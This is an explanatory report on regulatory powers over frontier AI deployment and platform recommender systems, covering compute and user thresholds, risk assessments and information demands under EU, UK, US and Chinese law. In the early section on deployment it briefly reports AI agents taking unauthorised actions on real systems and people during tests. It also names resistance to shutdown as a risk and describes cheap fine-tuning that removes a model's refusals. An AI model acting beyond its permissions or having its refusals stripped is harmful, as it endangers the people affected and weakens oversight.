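# Regulatory powers over the deployment of advanced AI and of recommender systems at large platforms

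## What is overseen and what powers a regulator can hold

Regulatory powers over AI deployment are a public authority's legal means to learn about, examine, permit, change or stop software that a company puts into use. This report covers two kinds of software. An advanced AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most laws and bills call it a "frontier model". A recommender system selects and orders the posts, videos or products that each user of a platform sees. Deployment includes public launch, release to a few customers, use inside the company, and any change to a running service.

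Lawmakers have mostly written separate laws for advanced AI and for large platforms' recommender systems, but regulators face much the same difficulty in overseeing either.

### How an advanced AI model reaches the public

A developer first trains the model by running a very large body of text, code and images through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program alters the parameters until the network predicts the material well. Further training on graded answers gets the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training determines what a model can do, and that every product built on the model inherits those abilities. Someone who inspects a single product, such as a homework helper, will not see them all.

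The next stage is internal use, when staff use the model for coding and research but outsiders cannot yet reach it. The model can already do harm at this stage if it works as an agent, taking actions by itself through software tools. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed that agents had acted on real computer systems and real people without permission during tests of their abilities. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A law that applies only once a product goes on sale does not cover this period.

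The developer may then offer a limited preview to selected customers or outside testers and fix some of the problems they find. General release makes the model available to anyone, through an app or through a programming interface that other companies use to build their own products. Some developers publish the model's parameters for download (an "open-weight" release), after which nobody can recall the copies. While the model is on offer, the developer continues to update it by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions, adjusting its filters or connecting it to new tools, sometimes without changing the product's name.

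How a model behaves also depends on where people use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business. The business lost money at first, but results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO". The same set-up at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The stakes were trivial, but a regulator who had seen only the test in Anthropic's offices would have expected a different result.

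### How a recommender system builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking code than most platforms, so its "For You" feed is a convenient example. When a user opens the app, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It then removes posts such as duplicates and those from blocked accounts. According to the documentation X (2026) released with its code, a machine-learning model then estimates, for each remaining post, the chance that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, mute its author or report it, among other reactions.

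Recommender systems guess how a user will behave from how similar users treated similar posts, and these guesses are not very good for any one person. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 primer from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are much better at predicting what large numbers of people will react to.

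Next the system combines the predictions into one score. It multiplies each probability by a weight, a number the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) draws the distinction that matters for oversight, between forecasting reactions and setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment about what each reaction is worth.

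In this invented example, Post A is a joke from a stranger, which the user will quite likely "like" and move on from. Post B is an argument from an account the user follows, and is more likely to draw a reply and more likely to draw a report. The weights below are those X published in August 2026. Li and Gao confirm the reply weight; the others come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code.

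| Reaction | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: points | Post B: chance | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.08 | 0.400 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.001 | −0.234 |
| Score | | | 0.277 | | 0.216 |

Post A ranks first. The negative weight on reports is huge because it multiplies the tiny probability of a report, not a count of reports already made. Even so, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers post B's score by more than a 40% chance of a like raises post A's.

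The system then re-ranks the posts, adjusting their scores based on the whole feed. X lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, so that one account does not fill the screen, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. The 0.75 multiplier lowers post A's score to 0.207, which moves post B to the top. A last filter removes spam, violent material and other posts that break the platform's rules.

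In the weights X published in 2023, a reply counted for 13.5. If that number is restored and the rest of the table stays the same, post B scores higher before any re-ranking, by 0.896 to 0.447. One edit to a configuration file can therefore reverse the order of two posts, but it may have little effect across millions of posts. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. When they swapped in the 2026 weights, the overall ordering barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means identical), and the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sources did not change significantly. This was a simulation without access to X's production logs, but if it is roughly right, a regulator who obtains the weights still cannot determine their effects from the weights alone.

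### Why the two raise one regulatory problem

The company knows far more about its system than the regulator does, and publishing code narrows the gap less than one might expect. When X released its code in January 2026, experts cited in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* objected that the release omitted the ranking weights, the training data and the final model. One of them, Gregor Wiedemann, noted that preferences once visible in the code are now inside a trained model, where reading the code does not reveal them. In May, X included a trained model with its code, but it was a "mini" version. X published the ranking weights in August, and Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reported that this release also included the filtering systems and a tool showing users how the ranking had treated their own posts. The imbalance is usually greater for an advanced AI model, because the developer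 holds the parameters, the training data, the unpublished test results and the usage logs, while an outsider can only use the model through a chat window.

Both kinds of system also change after launch. Platforms adjust their ranking weights often. Twitter had already updated its published file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* analysed the 2023 release. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act tacitly treats an AI system as having clear limits at deployment and fairly stable risk afterwards. They think this assumption works for much conventional AI but can easily fail for agents, which plan and adapt over long sequences of actions.

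Some harms become visible only at scale, even to the company. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and similar reactions. It wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and media, but the change also gave more reach to posts that provoked outrage. Although Facebook had all the data, it realised only in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. The Knight First Amendment Institute primer that describes this case cites it as evidence that engineers have very little control over the effects of their own ranking systems.

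Testing an AI model before release can miss rare failures that will occur often once the model is widely used. If a dangerous failure occurs once in a million conversations, a test of ten thousand conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day will produce it about a hundred times a day.

### Where they differ

Each major model release happens on a specific date, and releases are few enough that an authority could examine each one. The harm that most worries regulators could follow from a single bad decision: Schwab and colleagues list meaningful help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

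A feed has no comparable day because engineers change it continually, often after an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results. The harm is spread thinly over many people, which makes it hard to prove. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 X users that compared what they said they valued with what the algorithm showed them. The study found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values. Showing that this mismatch injures users would take a further argument.

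Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 4,965 active US users of X, which Nature Asia (2026) summarised. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues randomly assigned people to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Those on the algorithmic feed took up more conservative policy priorities and tended to follow conservative activists. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had almost no effect on their views or on whom they followed. By contrast, Li and Gao cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced users' exposure to like-minded sources and found no measurable change in attitudes. The size of the political effect is therefore uncertain and may well vary by platform. But the X experiment suggests that turning off an algorithmic feed does not necessarily undo its effects, so regulators may not always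 be able to fix the problem later.

The two kinds of system are also getting harder to tell apart. X ranks its feed with a model built on the design of Grok-1, a language model from its sister company xAI. In early 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X's deployment of Grok and extended its existing investigation into X's recommender systems, according to the Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026).

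### The powers, in rising order of force

| Power | What the regulator can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Require a company to announce a system, a launch or an incident | A developer gives notice of a new model |
| Information | Demand documents, data, explanations or reports | A platform hands over its ranking weights and past A/B tests |
| Inspection | Examine the system and its records directly, on site or remotely | Officials read the code and question the engineers |
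| Testing | Run its own trials on the system | Specialists try to get a model to help with a cyberattack |
| Approval | Make release unlawful until it has agreed | A developer waits for a decision before launch |
| Correction | Order a change, restriction or withdrawal after release | A platform must stop using a certain signal in its ranking |
| Penalty | Fine a company that breaks the rules | The company pays a share of its worldwide turnover |

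The power to test a system is usually part of the legal power to inspect, but testing requires more from both the company and the regulator. Black-box testing uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so any customer could do it. White-box testing also examines the system's internal workings, so the company has to grant deep access and the regulator needs staff who can use it.

The ranking is only approximate among the strongest powers. A fine leaves the system running, and a large company may prefer paying one to withdrawing a profitable product. The stronger powers also depend on the weaker ones. An authority that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's word when approving it, and one that cannot inspect a platform will struggle to tell whether it has obeyed an order.

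Bodies that evaluate AI models commonly seem to lack the power to act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU, and found that almost every body responsible for evaluating models lacked this power. If such a body discovers a danger, it has to rely on persuasion or publicity. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

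Approval is the one power in the table that works only before release. A company that needs permission, as makers of medicines and aircraft do, has to produce the evidence and loses money while the regulator deliberates. After release, the regulator has to find the harm and prove it, and the public bears the risk in the meantime. Control after release has the advantage of evidence from actual use, which no laboratory test can supply. It works badly where harm is sudden or permanent, or where copies of a model are already on other people's computers.

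Pre-release review falls between the two. A public body examines a system before launch, with or without the authority to block its release. Even without that authority, the body can find problems while they are still easy to fix, but the developer remains free to release the system anyway.

### The main laws

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to most online platforms since February 2024. National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement, and the Commission oversees the largest platforms. Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which in this law means society-wide harms from a platform. The Commission can require them to take corrective measures and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

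The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems into risk tiers by intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. General-purpose models come under separate rules, with further duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which here means large-scale harms from the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with these rules.

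The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires search services and services where users share content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material and of harm to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can demand information, carry out audits and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They require services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Rules issued in 2023 also require generative AI services with this capacity to undergo a security assessment if they are offered to the public.

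In the United States, states have passed their own laws, while the federal government has relied largely on executive action, which by 2026 extended to model releases. California's SB 53 of 2025, for example, ties its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues observe that neither term has a direct counterpart in the AI Act.

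## Deciding which companies and systems are covered

Every regulatory power needs a test to determine which companies and systems it covers. Lawmakers have used five: how much computing went into training a model, how much the company earns, what the model can do, how many people use the service, and what the system is for. A developer can estimate the computing for a training run before it begins, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists, or count a platform's users until people start using it. A power that applies before release therefore needs a test that can be applied by then.

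| Test | Current line | Who decides | How a company contests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (AI Act) | More than 10^25 operations | The company gives notice; the Commission can also designate models below the line | Arguments to the Commission, then the EU courts |
| Compute and revenue (California, New York, Illinois) | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million a year | The company, for itself | It defends itself if the state takes action |
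| Measured capability (US Executive Order 14409) | Classified | The director of the National Security Agency | No appeal, but taking part is voluntary |
| Users (DSA) | 45 million a month in the EU | The Commission | Objections to the Commission, then the EU courts |
| Intended use (AI Act) | Eight listed areas, plus safety parts of certain products | The company, subject to a national authority's check | A written case that the system poses no significant risk, then the courts |

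### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It serves as a proxy for the model's abilities, which are what regulators care about. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that judging models by their abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those abilities only after training or even after release. Using compute also keeps most small companies out of scope, since few can afford the largest training runs.

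A common rule of thumb gives the figure for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 arises because the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Take two invented models with 100 billion parameters each, one trained on 16 trillion tokens and the other on 17 trillion:

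- 6 × 100 billion × 16 trillion = 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU line
- 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion = 1.02 × 10^25, just over it

Users would struggle to tell the two models apart. The formula also leaves out later training, which the AI Act counts, so another 5 × 10^23 operations of fine-tuning would put the first model over the threshold too.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations matches the most advanced models and poses systemic risk, by which it means a risk of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It may argue in the same notice that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify, but the duties for systemic-risk models apply until it hears that the Commission has agreed. If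 the company does not notify the Commission, Article 52 of the Act, which Hannes Snellman reproduces, still lets the Commission designate the model as posing systemic risk.

The Act leaves room for dispute about what the company has to disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the Act as requiring both capabilities at the level of the most advanced models and a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. On that reading, a company could concede that its model is highly capable and still win by showing that it poses no such risk.

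The first condition also gets easier to contest every year, because the most advanced models keep improving while the compute threshold stays the same. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A model trained with that much compute is now well behind the leaders, but the Act still presumes that it matches them. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. MLex reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The threshold was still 10^25 as of September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

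Raising the threshold would worsen the opposite error of missing capable models that needed little training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet the model did about as well as leading American ones in DeepSeek's own tests. Developers can also get more from a small model by using more computation on each question. *Beyond Training* suggests that a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts may need only 10^24 training operations to reach an ability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. None of the thresholds it reviews counts the computation used to answer questions.

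The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Under its guidelines, a model generally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. ESM3 meets only the first criterion, although the guidelines allow exceptions. Designation can cover individual models that the threshold wrongly excludes, but only if someone notices them.

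The figures are also hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regime has an independent technical way to confirm how much compute a company used or whether it disclosed every training run. For now, authorities depend largely on the companies' own calculations.

### Revenue as a second test

California, New York and Illinois set a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and add a revenue test. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning. A developer becomes a "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

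The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figures. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities. Its original bill also required a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but the final version follows California. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

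The higher threshold covers far fewer companies. Schwab and colleagues note that Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both fall below it, based on estimated compute. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed it today, but the article cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

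No authority in these states designates which companies are covered. Each developer decides for itself whether the law applies and may face a penalty if it is wrong. New York and Illinois make this easier to police by requiring large developers to file a statement identifying themselves. The Illinois bill also requires the state to publish a list of those that have filed, so rivals and journalists could see who is missing. A developer accused of failing to file gets a hearing before the state can fine it.

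Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would escape the heavier duties, however capable its model. The test also lags behind a company's growth, so a developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become "large" until January 2028. Including affiliates' revenue stops a rich parent company from avoiding the duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But an affiliate must control the developer or share a controlling owner with it, so the revenue of a technology giant with a big minority stake does not count.

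Numerical thresholds written into a statute are slow to change. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, warned that its threshold might cover routine models and miss efficient ones. SB 53 only partly addresses this concern by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The department can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

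### Models kept in-house and models given away

The Commission's guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, therefore warns companies not to assume that unreleased models fall outside the AI Act. A company that used a model purely to research its successor could still argue that neither condition applied. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide. This argument is harder to make under California's definition, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training.

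Both regimes still cover models released with open weights. The AI Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. Under the guidelines, somebody who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the modifier cannot know that amount, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

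For the hypothetical 17-trillion-token model, a third of the training compute is 3.4 × 10^24 operations. Retraining it on 100 million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 6 × 10^19, less than a fifty-thousandth of that. The rule sensibly spares the many firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it also exempts a change that takes little compute and could make a model much more dangerous.

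### Measured capability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, is an attempt to measure the danger directly, though only for hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other security and science officials. Developers can ask about a model they are still building.

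The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer cannot appeal. A developer also has less need to appeal, because the order's framework is voluntary and expressly does not require a licence.

A capability test would catch an efficient small model that a compute threshold misses. But it can only be run after the model is trained, and the result depends on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to train a model to the test, but it also prevents companies from planning around the threshold and outsiders from checking that officials treat competing companies alike. A test of hacking ability would not flag a protein model such as ESM3, however good it became at designing dangerous proteins.

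### Number of users

Article 33 of the DSA sets the threshold for extra duties at 45 million average monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. Platforms must publish their own counts every six months, but the Commission can rely on other evidence if it doubts those counts. The platform then has ten working days to respond. The extra duties begin four months after designation, and the Commission lifts the designation if the count stays below the threshold for a year.

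Most of the argument is over who counts as a user. The fashion retailer Zalando had more than 83 million users, but argued that only about 30 million counted, because the platform rules apply to outside sellers' goods and not to its own stock. It based the lower figure on the outside sellers' share of sales. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025, ruling that the Commission could count all the visitors because Zalando could not show which of them had seen only its own goods. Telegram similarly combines public channels, which the platform rules can cover, with private chats, which they do not. It reported 41 million EU users in February 2024, just below the threshold of 45 million.

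Amazon argued more broadly that online shops do not pose systemic risk, which in the DSA means society-wide harm. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. A platform can therefore dispute its user count, or whether it is a platform at all, but unlike an AI developer it cannot avoid the strictest duties by showing that its service is safe. This makes the rule quick to apply, but it also exempts a small forum devoted to organising violence from duties that a large online shoe shop must meet.

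In September 2025, the General Court annulled the European Commission's decisions on the supervisory fees that Meta and TikTok owed. The DSA required the Commission to set out its method of counting users in a delegated act, and it had not done so.

### Intended use, and the attempt to include recommender systems

The AI Act's high-risk list classifies systems by purpose and covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services such as credit, and law enforcement. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices is also high-risk. Companies classify their own systems and can exempt a listed system by recording why it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. They cannot exempt a system that profiles people. A national authority can overrule the company, and the Commission can add new uses to the list. The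 weak point is that the company describes the purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so it is usually covered by the list only when somebody builds a listed product on it.

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating text for the AI Act that classed recommender systems as high-risk when very large social media platforms used them to recommend users' posts. It would not have covered Amazon's product suggestions. The platforms would have had to control the quality of their training data, keep technical records and automatic logs, and arrange human oversight. The final Act left these systems off the high-risk list.

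The entry was dropped in negotiations with the Council and the Commission. Those talks were private, but judging from the final Act's preamble, the likely reason was overlap with the DSA. According to the preamble, AI built into a very large platform already falls under the DSA's risk rules, and the platform is presumed to meet the matching AI Act duties unless significant new risks emerge. The final list does include AI intended to influence votes, but that does not cover a feed that a company designs to hold people's attention, even if the feed changes how they vote.

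The Parliament had reasonable grounds for its version. The DSA makes platforms assess the risks of their services, whereas the AI Act would have required detailed records of the ranking system itself, which would have helped investigators find out why a feed had changed. The experiment on X also suggests that switching off an algorithmic feed does not undo its effects. If so, that is a reason to impose duties before a system goes live.

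The case against the entry was stronger. It covered only platforms that the Commission had already designated under the DSA, so it would have brought in no new companies. It would not have created an approval power either, because companies assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses. The requirements are also poorly suited to feeds, because better training data improves a feed's predictions but not the weights the company puts on them. Engineers change feeds so often that platforms and regulators would have argued repeatedly over which changes needed a new assessment. And because the high-risk rules were postponed, none of these duties would have applied until December 2027, more than four years after the DSA's risk rules began to bind the first very large platforms.

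## Obtaining information from companies

Once a regulator knows which companies a law covers, it can learn a good deal about their systems without running them. The law requires companies to publish or file some documents, and the regulator has to ask for the rest. In both cases, the company has usually decided what to measure and record before any official sees the documents. A well-drafted law limits how far those choices determine what the regulator learns.

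### Notices and published frameworks

The first document a regulator receives about an advanced AI model is usually a notice that its training compute has crossed the EU threshold or soon will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces that article of the AI Act, the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, therefore learns that a powerful model is coming but not what it can do. Platforms send no comparable notice about a new ranking system, because the DSA has no equivalent of China's algorithm filing.

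The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer in California to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it intends to manage the danger from its models. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities could be catastrophic, how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and how it handles risks from using a model internally. The developer must then follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have similar rules, although Illinois developers will not need a framework until January 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

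The drawback is that a developer can make violations less likely by promising little. SB 53 also gives a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change, so the public may learn of a weaker promise after it has taken effect. New York's wording is somewhat stricter. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A legislature could go further by requiring each framework to name the tests, the results that would stop a release and the person who decides.

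In the EU, the safety chapter of the code of practice sets out the AI Act's general duties in more detail. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They must send the AI Office a framework, but need to publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk as the Act defines it. Meta did not sign, so it must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

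### Risk assessments

A risk assessment applies those general promises to a particular system. *Article 55* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Under the code, a developer records the results in a "model report", which it gives the AI Office before placing the model on the market. The report describes the model and its safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

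The state laws require developers to publish a "transparency report" by the time they release a model, summarizing their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. EU officials get more detail, but the American reports are public, so researchers and rival companies can check them for mistakes. A law could require both a full report for the regulator and a shorter one for the public.

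All three state laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from this use. The word "any" weakens this requirement, because a developer that does few assessments will have little to report. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule just by informing the state in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it.

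For very large online platforms, Article 34 of the DSA requires an assessment at least once a year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. The platform must consider four kinds of systemic risk in the DSA's sense:

- the spread of illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights
- effects on civic debate, elections and public security
- effects on gender-based violence, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being

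The assessment must cover how the recommender system contributes to these risks. The platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request.

Article 34 largely lets the platform choose what to measure, and accurate figures can still mislead. Suppose users post 1,000 illegal videos and the platform removes 100 of them, 95 of which its own software found. The platform can report that it detected 95% of removed videos "proactively", although 900 illegal videos are still up. Averages can also mislead. If a ranking change adds an hour of viewing a day for 3% of teenagers and nothing for the rest, the average rises by less than two minutes (0.03 × 60 = 1.8).

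The first published assessments had related faults. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, an alliance of campaigning and research organisations, reviewed them in March 2025 with the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and found that platforms wrote mostly about harmful posts by users and much less about their own design choices, including recommender systems. Platforms also described their safeguards at length without giving the data outsiders would need to judge whether they worked, so the reports were more useful for understanding company policy than as evidence about feeds.

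The assessments also came out late. The first platforms had to complete theirs by the end of August 2023, but the DSA lets platforms wait to publish them until three months after receiving the subsequent audit report. Most of the first assessments appeared in November 2024, about fifteen months after they were completed, and engineers had changed the feeds many times by then.

Asking the Commission for a copy was no faster. The Commission refused a request, registered in 2023, for a large social media company's risk assessment. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2024, issued a recommendation in November 2025 and closed the case in May 2026, finding maladministration. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to release a document. A fixed publication date that does not depend on the audit would help more than a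 right to complain.

Companies have some legitimate secrets. For instance, publishing a full account of how a platform detects spam would help spammers. The DSA allows a platform to remove confidential passages from the public version, but the platform must give the Commission the complete text and the reasons for each deletion. SB 53 also allows redactions and requires the developer to keep the unredacted text for five years. However, it does not expressly give the state a right to read that text, which one more sentence in the law could have done.

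### Demands for documents and interviews

Standing reports cover only what lawmakers anticipated, so a regulator has to ask for any other information. The AI Act makes this easier by requiring developers to keep certain documents ready. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must keep an up-to-date technical record of how they trained and tested a model, including the results, and give it to the AI Office on request.

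Article 91 lets the Commission require the developer to provide that record and anything else it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information.

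The European Commission has been able to request information under Article 91 of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, however, the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and formal powers as a fallback. These dialogues are quicker, and engineers may be franker when lawyers aren't drafting every answer. But the fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so the AI Office would be wise to repeat any important question under Article 91.

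Article 67 of the DSA gives the Commission a similar power over very large platforms, which it can exercise by simple request or by formal decision. A platform can ignore a simple request without penalty but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. A formal decision compels an answer, though the platform can challenge it in court. Fines for incorrect or misleading information can reach 1% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act.

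However, the DSA also lets the Commission question anyone who may know about a suspected infringement through their trade or profession, including the platform's auditors, while Article 91 names only the model's developer. This gap is significant for AI agents because several companies often share the work of building and running them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties based on developers' disclosures do not adequately address this division of responsibility.

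The UK's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom stronger powers to compel answers than the Commission has under the DSA. Ofcom can send a company an information notice and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. Failing to comply or knowingly giving false information can be a crime, and the named manager can also be liable for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. During an investigation, Ofcom can require current and former staff to attend an interview, whereas the Commission can interview people only if they consent.

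The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gained similar powers in February 2026. It can now demand technical reports on AI models and summon witnesses (Hersey, 2026, *UK data watchdog to use new powers*). Because its remit is personal data, it could ask whether a model reveals facts about real people, but not whether the model helps someone build a weapon.

Ofcom's record shows why precise questions matter. Under earlier rules for video platforms, it asked the operator of OnlyFans how its age checks worked. The company said its software required further proof of age from anyone who looked younger than 23, but the threshold was actually set at 20. Ofcom fined it £1.05 million in March 2025. The case was fairly simple because Ofcom could compare the number it was given with the real setting. Ofcom also fined TikTok £1.875 million in 2024 for giving inaccurate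 figures on how many families used its parental controls. TikTok didn't supply accurate figures until more than seven months after the original deadline.

The power works less well against a company that refuses to comply. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the US message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to provide its risk assessment and revenue figures, and 4chan said it would not pay.

### A weak request and a strong one

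Suppose that the Commission wants to know whether a short-video platform's recommender system keeps teenagers watching late at night. This would be a weak request:

> Please explain how your recommender system works and what you do to protect younger users.

The platform could answer truthfully by copying its help pages. It could choose which version of the feed to describe and which safeguards to mention, and the Commission would struggle to show that the reply was misleading or incomplete.

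A stronger request, issued as a formal decision under Article 67, would state that its purpose was to check compliance with Article 34. It might then read:

> By 14 September, provide the following for the video feed in France and Germany from 1 January to 30 June 2026, and for accounts that you know or estimate to belong to people under 18:
>
> 1. Every signal and weight in the ranking formula, with the date of each change and the document approving it.
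> 2. The plan, full results and final decision for each A/B test of a ranking change, including changes you did not adopt.
> 3. A data file, with definitions, showing the number of users in each test group and their viewing time between midnight and 5 a.m. at the median, 90th and 99th percentiles.
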